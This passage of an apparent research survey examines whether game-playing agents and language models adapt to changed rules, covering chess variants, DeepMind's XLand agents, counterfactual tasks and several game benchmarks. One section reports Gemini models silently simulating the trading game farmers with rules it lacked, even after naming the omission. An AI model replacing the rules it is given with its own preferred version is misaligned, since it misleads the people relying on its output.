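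The model could still win because capturing pieces serves both goals. In standard chess, a player who wins material can usually force checkmate later, and Stockfish's best move is often to take an undefended piece. A model that has learned to copy such moves will also take undefended pawns in Horde, where Black must capture them to win. The model's 45 wins, nearly half of them against the weakest opponent, are about what we might expect if it kept playing ordinary chess, so they don't show that it adopted the new goal.

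As a simple control, an experimenter could test a program that captures whatever it can take safely and otherwise moves at random. If that program won about as many games playing Black as the model did, safe captures would be enough to explain the model's wins. The experimenter could also set up positions in which Black can win only by giving up its queen for one of the last few pawns. By ordinary piece values this is a very bad trade, so a model that reliably found it would be doing more than winning material.

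### A game in which capturing loses

Antichess, or losing chess, separates the two goals much more clearly. Players must capture whenever they can, check has no effect, and the first player to lose every piece wins. The habit of winning material, which helps Black in Horde, is therefore a disadvantage in antichess.

Antichess changes the legal moves as well as the objective, so a model might fail just because it wasn't trained with compulsory captures. An experimenter could avoid this by restricting the model to legal moves and scoring only positions where it has a real choice, ideally between protecting a piece and giving it away. As in misère Hex, a random player would be a good opponent, because a model would lose nearly every game to it only if the model were still skilfully protecting its own pieces.

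Nobody appears to have published such a test on a network trained only on standard chess. EngineLab's transfers from variants with inverted objectives come closest, but according to its repository, the programs use hand-written features and a shallow search, not neural networks.

Mészáros and colleagues' transformer would open a game of antichess exactly as it opens a game of chess, because its input contains the position but not the winning condition. Heavy losses in antichess would confirm that its captures in Horde came from habit, but Irpan and Song's objection to hidden changes would apply. A language model can read the new rules, but this may not be enough. In Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* (2026), two leading models gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under altered rules as under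 standard ones.

### General rules or familiar patterns?

Mészáros and colleagues interpret their results as compositional generalization, which means combining known parts in new ways. For example, a player who knows how one queen moves can handle three queens without further lessons. The puzzle results support this interpretation, as does the high share of legal moves on boards that the researchers had removed from training. The order of learning also fits. In one example they followed through training, the model first learned to move only its own pieces, and later learned which moves were good.

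On the other reading, the model learned which moves usually go with which arrangements of pieces, and does well when enough of an arrangement is familiar. Its tendency to play d2–d4 and c2–c4 in Chess960 fits this reading. So does the decline in legal moves on stranger boards, because the rules for moving a knight don't depend on how many knights there are. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that a language model that has really learned the rules might need longer in an unfamiliar position, but shouldn't break them more often. The transformer's legal moves fell from 100% to about 97% with surplus pieces and 90% with many knights. This suggests that it had learned something close to the rules, but that its accuracy still depended partly on familiarity.

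Most of the test positions also came from games between people, which cover a small, orderly part of the positions that legal moves can reach. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained several kinds of network on 10 million human games to work out the exact position from a list of moves. They then tested the networks on games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. On human games, accuracy largely stopped improving once the networks had about 18 million weights. On random games of the same length, clear differences between the networks remained up to the largest size, about 43 million. The random games exposed failures to keep track of the board that good results on human games had hidden. Random games would also be a useful test of the transformer's legal moves.

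Both readings could be true of the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers decoded a move from the activity in each layer of its network and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its ability to look ahead was working normally, but later layers favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

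This happened in standard chess, where safe play is usually sensible. In a variant that rewards sacrifices, the same preference for safe play could hurt the network's play much more. Its moves alone wouldn't show whether it had missed the right move or found it and then rejected it.

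## Does training on many rule sets teach an agent to adapt to new ones?

The chess transformer trained under one set of rules, so it never had to learn what to do when rules change. Designers can instead write a generator that produces many different games and train the agent on a new one every few minutes. A game with new rules is then another sample from the generator, as a new level is in Procgen.

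No fixed way of playing works across all the rule sets in such a collection. If the agent receives a description of the rules, training can teach it to use the description. Otherwise, it must work out the rules by playing.

### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly. The agent plays the same game several times in a row, in k trials, before it moves on to another game. The game resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until all k trials are over. Training raises

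J(π) = E_G[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k],

where R₁ is the total reward in the first trial, R₂ the total in the second, and so on, and E_G is the average over games from the generator. The policy π bases each action on everything the agent has seen in the current game, so a failed experiment in trial 1 can change what it does in trial 2. In testing the weights stay fixed, and the agent can adapt only through its memory.

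Most randomly generated games are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so DeepMind's XLand project used an automatic curriculum, a program that picks suitable games during training (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The program runs the agent and a randomly acting policy ten times each on every proposed task. The task enters training only if the agent seldom scores very high, the agent nearly always beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. As the agent improves, easy tasks drop out and harder ones qualify. Removing this filter in one experiment reduced performance by about 65%.

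### XLand

XLand tasks take place in three-dimensional worlds that a program builds from tiles and ramps. The worlds contain cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and one or two other players. A goal is a statement about how things are arranged, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". In general it lists several options, each with one or more conditions, and the reward at a given moment is

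r(s) = max over options of (min over the option's conditions of φ(s)),

where φ(s) is 1 if the condition holds in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The agent therefore earns a point at every step in which all the conditions of at least one option hold. An episode has 900 steps and lasts two minutes.

The agent sees the world in the first person and receives its goal in coded form, but it doesn't see its reward. Objects obey the same physics in every task, so this first version of XLand tests level shifts, objective shifts and unfamiliar opponents, but not rule shifts. Goals can be negated, so the agent practices something like misère play, which the Hex networks never did.

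Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 1,678 combinations of a world and a game kept out of training, each with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. This is a low bar, because one point out of 900 counts as some reward. By a better measure, in 90% of tasks the agent scored at least 82% of a reference score built from the best earlier agents.

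Another experiment tested whether the agent was acting on the goal it was given. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as it did when they also wiped its memory at the switch. In XLand, no single habit earns reward under every goal, so the agent had to learn to use the goal it was given. The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin because running right always earned the reward.

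The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including some that the generator would rarely or never produce. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, although upper floors in the training worlds always had ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. The throwing may have been a search for a solution or just what the agent does when nothing else works. The agent failed tasks that required several such ramps.

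In another task, the target lay across an inescapable chasm, and the agent fell in. The training worlds had no inescapable regions, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to assume it couldn't get trapped. The variety in XLand had stopped the agent from relying on a particular goal or map, but it could still rely on anything true of every training world.

Fine-tuning raised the agent's score on a selection of the hand-written tasks from 39% to 77% of the 900-point ceiling. The agent trained for 100 million more steps on each task, which took about half an hour. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached 9%.

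### Production rules and AdA

DeepMind's next version, XLand 2.0, also varied the rules. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added production rules. When a rule's condition is met, the objects in the condition vanish and the objects listed in the rule appear. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a nearby black cube with a purple cube.

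To build a task, the generator picks a goal and then works backwards, adding one to four rules that the player must trigger to create the objects in the goal. It scatters up to ten useless objects around the world and adds dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs. Finally, it randomly selects what to hide, which can be a whole rule, one kind of object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation in a condition, such as "near" or "touching". The player always knows the goal and how many rules exist, even when it can't read the rules.

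The agent, AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), is a transformer with a long memory. Unlike the first XLand agent, it receives its reward as an input. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six trials per task.

### A task with one hidden rule

A small example shows what this training rewards. Suppose the goal is to hold a black cube, and the world contains a yellow sphere, a purple sphere and a purple pyramid, but no cube. There are two rules:

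- Visible: near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid) → nothing
- Hidden: near(yellow sphere, purple sphere) → black cube

Each trial lasts 20 seconds, and the agent earns a point for every second it holds the cube. The agent needs 6 seconds to bring two objects together and 2 seconds to pick up the cube. Suppose also that the agent has learned from other tasks to expect rules about pairs of objects.

The visible rule is a dead end because it destroys the yellow sphere and the pyramid. An agent that avoids it has two pairs left to try. If it starts with the two spheres, it holds the cube after 8 seconds and earns 12 points. If it starts with the purple sphere and the pyramid, nothing happens, so it doesn't get the cube until 14 seconds and earns 6 points. It therefore averages 9 points in the first trial. After that, an agent that remembers which pair works earns 12 points per trial, while one with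 no memory of earlier trials keeps averaging 9. Over five trials, the agent with memory averages 57 points in total and the one without averages 45.

An agent that couldn't read the visible rule would do worse. If it tried the three pairs in random order, half the time it would run into the dead end before the right pair and earn nothing in that trial.

If the hidden rule instead makes the cube from the purple sphere and the pyramid, the agent still sees the same things at the start. An agent with a fixed habit of bringing the spheres together first would earn 12 points per trial in the original task but only 6 in this one. An agent that adapts still averages 9 in the first trial and earns 12 in later ones. A score that rises over the trials in both versions therefore rules out a lucky habit, which could explain a high score in one version.

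Bauer and colleagues built four "Same Signature" tasks on this principle. According to the project's website, *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, the tasks look identical to AdA on the first step, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. In one, the player has to bring together two objects of matching colour. In another, the player has to destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, or the sphere will destroy that object.

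### Scores over repeated trials

AdA's main test used 1,000 tasks from the training generator. The landscapes were new, and none of the combinations of goal and rules had appeared in training. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA's score rose with more trials. Scores improved most between one trial and two and kept improving up to 13, though AdA had never trained with more than six. Its weights were fixed, so the improvement must have come from what it had seen during the test.

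The scores are percentages of what AdA scored after fine-tuning on the test tasks. A score near 100% therefore means that AdA did about as well without the fine-tuning as with it, which could still be far from the best possible play.

AdA also didn't seem to explore more when it had more time. It was given the number of trials remaining, yet it scored the same in the first of eight trials as when it had only one. A player with seven more attempts can sometimes gain by giving up reward early to learn the rules. Bauer and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged this, since the agent was rewarded in every trial and later rewards counted for less.

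For a comparison with people, 100 players attempted 30 hand-written tasks. Each player first practised on 23 other tasks, then attempted each of the 30 with one, two, three, five or eight trials. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' did, especially over the first few trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing how steeply scores rose is more reliable than comparing the scores themselves. AdA had also played for the equivalent of more than a century in XLand, although the players had a lifetime of experience handling real objects.

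One exception is a task called Spacer Tool, in which two objects must end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could solve this and AdA couldn't. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people at another task, which had fully visible rules and eight objects to combine on a high plateau, probably because people found it hard to control.

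Meta-reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce this kind of adaptation. In Alchemy, the earlier benchmark that inspired production rules, a small transformer did only slightly better than a random strategy. In XLand 2.0, a network with ordinary recurrent memory didn't adapt, and choosing training tasks at random worked much worse than using a curriculum. One of the successful curricula was a version of the regret-based replay that helped the maze agents.

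Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better on the test tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more. But the larger pool had ten times as many games and more than twelve times as many worlds, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variety of rules.

### Open versions and more controlled tests

DeepMind's experiments were too expensive for most researchers to repeat. AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialized chips. *XLand-100B* (2024) explains that meta-reinforcement learning needs many different tasks, so earlier work used either very simple tasks or a small range of hard ones.

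*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moves the goals and rules of XLand to a flat grid, which takes less compute. It runs at millions of steps per second and comes with millions of ready-made tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses a set of one million tasks. In each, the agent must trigger up to two rules before it can reach the goal, and up to two other rules lead to dead ends. *Kinetix* (2024) applies open-ended training to physics-based control tasks.

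The grid version is simpler to look at but gives the agent less information, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes clear:

| | Goal | Rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | Given | Same physics in every task | Not shown |
| XLand 2.0 | Given | Visible, partly hidden or hidden | Shown at each step |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Not given | Not given | One reward at the end, if the agent reached the goal |

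An agent in XLand-MiniGrid has to discover the goal as well as the rules, which addresses part of the complaint that these systems make tasks easy by telling the agent the goal.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of variety that AdA's experiments changed together. Its test game is a 9×9 grid in which each cell gives a certain reward, and the agent should find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The researchers could rearrange the cells so that any two might be neighbours, and could change the rewards. They held out some arrangements and some reward functions, and varied how many of each the agent trained on. Training on more of either improved results on held-out tasks, but the performance gap between training and test tasks closed only when the agent had trained on a diverse mixture of both.

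These are level and objective shifts, not rule shifts, but the result is a reason for caution about large task counts. An agent trained on a million maps with three objectives may learn little about a fourth objective. According to the study, this kind of training also encourages an agent to expect a narrow range of reward functions. Those expectations save time only when the new objective resembles the old ones, and otherwise they slow the agent down.

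### Language models that train on games

After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in a stage called post-training. Games are convenient for this because a program can generate them without limit and score them automatically. Researchers hope that the model will learn ways of reasoning that help in other games, and perhaps in mathematics or programming.

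In *Play to Generalize* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that accepts images, on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved on Atari games it hadn't trained on, and on questions in mathematics and other subjects, although its game training included no worked solutions or equations. It outscored models trained specifically on such questions. Training on two games together helped more than training on either one alone, which is some evidence that variety helps, though two games are a very small sample.

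*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and meta-reinforcement learning on increasingly hard versions of Sokoban, with more boxes, and Minesweeper, with more mines. Both models performed worse as the difficulty rose, but the meta-trained model stayed ahead at every level, by 10% in the hardest version of Sokoban and 5% in the hardest Minesweeper. The rules stayed the same, so these results are evidence only about adapting to harder levels, not to new rules.

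A reward for winning may also teach tricks that suit only one game. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that if a model learns only from who won, training can't distinguish these tricks from reasoning that would work elsewhere. It adds one reward for abstract reasoning that doesn't depend on the game and another for reasoning that develops during play. The trained models improved substantially on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and programming, with especially large gains in competition mathematics. But the extra rewards directly favour a general style of reasoning, so these gains don't show that rewarding wins alone would have been enough.

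To interpret such results, we need to know what the new test has in common with the training. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains models on many text games and tests them on new random versions of those games and on puzzles from a separate collection, Reasoning Gym. A model that improved only on the new versions would have learned to play the training games. Improvement on the puzzles could come from broader reasoning, but also from following the answer format more reliably. A useful control would be a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on a single game. If that model improved as much on the puzzles, the variety of games would not explain the improvement.

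### How new are the held-out tasks?

The held-out tasks in XLand are new combinations of familiar parts. Bauer and colleagues estimate that XLand 2.0 has at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they reach this number with only four shapes, three colours and seven relations. These give 12 kinds of object and about a thousand possible conditions for a rule (7 × 12 × 12). AdA's pool had 500,000 games with at least one rule each, so the average condition must have appeared around 500 times or more. AdA had therefore probably encountered nearly every kind of rule in the test games, even though the games themselves were new to it.

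AdA's goal format also limits what it can do. Six numbers describe the goal: whether it is negated, which relation it involves, and the shape and colour of two objects. These numbers cannot express goals such as "hold the cube for exactly three seconds" or "finish with as few objects as possible". A person could explain such a goal to another player in a sentence, but AdA would need new inputs and more training to pursue it.

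Researchers rarely test agents on environments very unlike those the training generator produces, partly because they expect little from such tests. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) trained learning algorithms on random grid worlds and applied them to ten very different environments, including a simulated humanoid. The researchers left these results out of the main text because many of the gaps between training and test environments were unrealistically large.

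Defenders of broad training can reply that an agent doesn't need to handle every imaginable game. If the generator is wide enough, most of the changes an agent meets later will resemble ones it has trained on, even if the exact combination is new. People rely on experience in the same way. The XLand agent had never played hide and seek, but it had played many games in which its goal was to see another player, and it became good at both hiding and seeking. By this argument, Spacer Tool and the chasm are reasons to add tools and traps to the generator.

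Training on many rule sets is a reasonable way to build a useful agent. But if nearly everything the agent meets is of a familiar kind, good scores are evidence that the designers chose the right variety, and don't show much about how the agent would handle a kind of change they didn't think of. It is also hard to know when a generator produces a wide enough range of rules. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of training environments, that there are established ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but that researchers have done much less work on measuring its diversity.

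An experimenter could test how far an agent's learning generalizes by removing one kind of rule from the generator that produces its training games. One agent would train without any rule that takes effect when two objects touch, and another would train on the full range. Both would then play games with a hidden rule about touching. If the first agent needed only a trial or two more than the second, it would have learned a way of experimenting that works beyond the rules it trained on. If it never tried touching objects together, it would have learned only which experiments were useful during training.

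## Can language models follow stated rules that differ from familiar ones?

A language model can receive any rule that fits in a few sentences, whereas AdA could receive only the goals that its six numbers can express. An inability to receive the new rule therefore can't explain why a language model plays badly after an announced change. But the model's training text contains far more about ordinary chess than about any variant, so it may keep applying the ordinary rules after receiving new ones.

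### Changing one familiar convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well and changed one convention in each to make what they call counterfactual tasks. The method stays the same, but the answers change. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9, and in both cases we add the columns and carry where needed.

A model could fail a counterfactual task because it misread or ignored the new convention, so each task comes with an easy comprehension check. In the base 9 check, the model has to name the number that comes after a given one, such as 10 after 8.

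In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model has to judge whether a four-move opening is legal. This is a level shift, since the pieces move as usual. In ordinary chess, White can begin by moving a knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, White's knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3 in one move. Half of the 400 test openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%.

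Another task uses the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or number, is the same on all three or different on all three. The changed version requires exactly two of the three numbers to match. The model saw 12 cards and had to find the one that formed a set with a given pair.

The table shows GPT-4's scores when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

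| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition (base 10, base 9) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Legality of chess openings | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set | 100% | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4 always stated correctly where the swapped knights and bishops started, but it failed to use this when judging openings, where it did hardly better than guessing. The result for SET is less clear because the changed game is also harder. Only one card completes any given pair in ordinary SET, but either of two cards would under the new rule, so the model has to look for both.

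Familiarity seems to explain much of the loss in arithmetic. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. But 16 worked examples raised its score in base 9 to 88%, so with enough help it could largely follow an unusual convention. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model.

### Newer models on chess and tic-tac-toe

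Familiarity still affected the models newer than GPT-4 that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, which used only the standard rules, GPT-5 with a moderate amount of reasoning proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, even though it wrote about five times as much reasoning for them as for familiar ones. Altered rules also caused trouble in Co and Konuganti's test, where two leading models gave away far more of their winning chances in atomic chess than in standard chess.

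Tests that use pictures are also harder to interpret, because a model that gives the familiar answer may be reciting it or may have failed to see the change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) removed or replaced one piece in images of the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), then asked five models to count the pieces. Three reasoning models scored above 26%, and the other two scored below 10%.

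Models cope much better when only the wording changes. A classic disguise for tic-tac-toe asks two players to take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in a magic square, the winning triples are exactly the eight lines of a tic-tac-toe board:

```
8  1  6
3  5  7
4  9  2
```

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) restated tic-tac-toe in several ways that kept the game tree the same and had each model play 100 games per version. Performance stayed largely the same. Some models did worse on particular versions, but no weakness appeared across all of them. In their written reasoning, the models often recognized the disguised game from its rules.

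A model that recognizes tic-tac-toe can use what it remembers about the game, so these games don't rule out that it plays from memory. But the models still made mistakes, even in this simple game. The study argues that if faulty memory caused those mistakes, play should get worse whenever a model fails to recognize the game.

### Simulating a game from its rules

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested rule-following separately from strategy. They gave four language models the GDL files of 35 games and used a GDL interpreter to check the answers. There were four tasks:

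- Given a state and a move, write the next state.
- Given a state, list every legal move.
- Given five moves, write the state they lead to from the start of the game.
- Choose five legal moves from the start and write the resulting state.

An answer is a set of facts, which the researchers scored in two ways. If Y is the correct set and Y′ the model's, the overlap score is |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|, and the exact score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 otherwise. In tic-tac-toe, a state has ten facts, one for each cell and one for whose turn it is. If the model puts the wrong mark in one cell, the two sets share 9 facts out of 11 different ones. The overlap is 0.82, which looks good, but a game that continued from this state would be a different game. The exact scores are therefore more informative:

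| Model | Next state | Legal moves | State after five moves | Five chosen moves and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Newer models have surpassed all four. The prompts also limited the models to giving only the answer. This probably hurt Llama's performance most, because the other three can reason before they answer.

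Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 95.6% to 73.4% occurs before errors can accumulate over several moves. The model scored 86.3% when it had to work out the starting state and then apply just one move. If each of the next four moves succeeded 95.6% of the time, we would expect a score of 0.863 × 0.956⁴, or about 72%, after five moves. This is close to the actual result, so the model was about as reliable on later moves as on a single one.

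More than half of the initial loss came from two small checkers games, where the model's score dropped from 100% to 0%. The starting state in these games lists the white squares. No rule carries them forward, so they should disappear from the description after the first move, but the models often kept them.

None of the four tasks uses the `goal` rules, which determine who wins. The 35 games include misère versions of Connect Four, Othello, Dots and Boxes and a large tic-tac-toe, but these should be no different from the originals for these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on five-move sequences in both versions of Connect Four, but these scores don't show whether it would try to avoid making a line of four in the misère version.

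### Rules that look like mistakes

The Gemini models also silently corrected the rules of a trading game called farmers. In GDL, a player keeps goods from one turn to the next only if a rule says so. The file for farmers lacks two such rules, probably by accident, so a player who buys or grows one kind of item loses any other kinds. The models let the player keep them.

When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules, but it still simulated the game as though they were there. Similarly, GPT-4 could locate the swapped knights but misjudged the openings. In the game farmers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact score fell from 95% for single moves to 30% for sequences of five.

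A person reading these rules might also assume that buying wheat doesn't make your wool vanish. Filling in an obvious omission is usually helpful, but the prompt asked for the exact state under the rules provided. In a rule-change experiment, the odd rule may be what is being tested. If an experimenter deliberately made goods vanish, a model with this tendency would follow a more sensible rule instead of the stated one. The obvious remedy is to say in the prompt that unusual rules are intentional, and then check whether the errors go away.

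### What happens when the words change

Świechowski and colleagues also renamed everything in the files except GDL's keywords, as the Stanford competition did. They tried numbered placeholders such as `term12`, unrelated dictionary words and random strings. For example, "cell" became `openvessel` in one version and `AoinIj6` in another. The rules stayed the same. The table shows the exact scores after five moves.

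| Names in the file | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still got nearly two thirds of the sequences exactly right when random strings replaced the names. A model that could only recite familiar games should have failed almost completely, so Gemini must have been applying the rules in the file. Its accuracy fell nine points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but a test with only 35 games could easily miss a real drop of this size.

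Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss from renaming mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its score even in the versions where it did best.

Hiding which game is being played can't be the only cause of the losses, because all three kinds of renaming hide it about equally well, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points lower with dictionary words than with random strings. The researchers suggest that the words' ordinary meanings interfere with the rules, and that placeholders are easy to confuse because they look so similar. Meaningful names may help by making it easier to keep track of what each symbol stands for.

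Renaming pieces and changing rules work best together. Suppose a model is tested on chess with both ordinary and changed rules, once with the usual piece names and once with random strings as names. If the model fails only when a piece called a "rook" moves diagonally, the familiar name is probably leading it to apply the old rule. If it does equally badly with random strings, the changed game may be harder to simulate.

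### Games that a language model invents

Simulating a game correctly isn't enough to win it. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, present gg-bench, which tests whether models can play unfamiliar games well. They made it in four stages:

1. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, code to run each game and an explanation of the possible moves. This cost $1,162.
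2. Automatic filters removed games that crashed, took too long or had too many possible moves.
3. A reinforcement learning agent trained on each game by self-play for a million steps. The researchers saved four versions of it along the way. In matches, each version also simulates 100 continuations before it moves.
4. The researchers kept a game only if one saved version beat another more than 80% of the time. The loser became the opponent for the language models.

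The last stage ensures that every opponent is beatable. It left 126 games, in which the stronger versions beat the chosen opponents 91% of the time on average. The filters also raised the share of number games from 20% to 37% and reduced the share of combat games, whose winning conditions are harder to program, from 31% to 9%.

Each language model played 30 matches of every game and was given the rulebook, the current state and a list of legal moves. Models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their matches. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31%, DeepSeek-R1 33% and o1 36%. All of these models are now old. GPT-4o lost mostly because its opponent outplayed it, and only a small share of its failures were invalid moves. It isn't clear how many matches random moves would win, so a random player would be a useful comparison.

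If a game's code doesn't match its rulebook, a model can lose because it followed the rules it was given. Verma and colleagues checked ten games by hand and found that the code matched the rulebook in all ten, but that result is still compatible with errors in up to about a quarter of the full set.

*GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 generated strategy games whose players include GPT-6 Astra, checks its rulebooks more thoroughly. To test the checking method, the researchers planted rule changes in the code of ten games. The method flagged 66 of the 68 cases where the change mattered and none of the harmless ones. In the real games, it found one bug, which affected about 1% of matches, and some sentences that left out details.

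### Arcade games in text

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 118 arcade-style games written in VGDL. A program translates the rules into English and shows the screen as a grid of text characters. The model chooses one action at a time and, in the standard test, doesn't see its earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini won only about 10% of its attempts across all the games. The researchers then tested nine models on six of the games, with 25 attempts each. The table compares three of these models with OLETS, a search program that won an earlier competition on such games.

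| Game | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | OLETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 28% | 80% | 100% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 44% | 60% | 96% | 68% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 52% | 56% | 68% | 24% |
| Sokoban, levels by human designers | 0% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Zelda | 72% | 64% | 76% | 76% |

Gemini 3 Flash beat the search program in Escape and on both kinds of Sokoban level, although it had no simulator to try out moves. No language model won any attempt at Boulderdash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and falling boulders that can trap the player.

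Models sometimes failed because they misapplied a stated rule. When the player picks up a key, the player's symbol changes from `nokey` to `withkey`. The prompt explained this, but some models reacted as if the player had disappeared. In other cases, a model kept walking into a wall between it and a key. Models did this for an average of 137 consecutive steps in games they lost, compared with 14 in games they won.

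The harness may be partly why the models walk into walls, since a model that doesn't see its earlier moves can't notice that it has just tried the same thing. Li and colleagues gave six of the models a history of their play, and the results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 16% to 64% in Aliens but fell from 36% to 8% in Escape, and none of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

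### Stated rules with a hidden state

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models on 474 games in which the rules are public but the state is hidden. In a simple example, the environment picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2, or whether it equals a particular number. Two well-chosen questions always identify the number. Each game has five difficulty levels, for a total of 2,370 tasks.

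| Model | Success rate | Average turns when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7% | 10.1 |

These success rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the games. They dropped games that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 found too easy or too hard, so related models were bound to score in the middle. The rates also depend on formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 316 answers in an invalid format, which is about half of its failures if this count comes from the main test.

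Fan and colleagues also tested whether models could drop information they later learned was wrong. The environment answered the model's second question incorrectly and corrected the answer one turn later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74% to 58%, and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 37%. A model that has to drop a familiar rule faces a similar problem, since it must also give up every conclusion that depended on the rule.

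### Legal moves, consequences and good play

To follow new rules in a game, a model has to know which moves are legal, work out what they do and choose a good one. The tests differ in which of these they measure:

| Test | Legal moves | Consequences of moves | Good play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess openings (Wu and colleagues) | Tested | Needed to follow the opening | Not tested |
| GDL files (Świechowski and colleagues) | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
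| gg-bench (Verma and colleagues) | Supplied | Needed to plan | Tested |
| Arcade games (Li and colleagues) | Actions supplied | Needed to plan | Tested |

A model can be much better at predicting the result of a move than at listing the legal moves. In the GDL version of chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the exact next state 85% of the time but produced a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time. The second task is stricter, because a long list is wrong if it omits a single move. A player doesn't need the whole list, but it can't choose a good move that it has overlooked.

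Whether to give models a list of legal moves is therefore an important choice. In *Game Arena* (2026), models play chess without a list and lose if they fail to give a legal move in four attempts, so a loss may have nothing to do with strategy. *ChessArena* (2025) found that supplying the list nearly eliminates illegal moves but can make play worse. Models without extended reasoning often picked a move from the list with little analysis, whereas without the list they considered what each piece could do and often found better moves.

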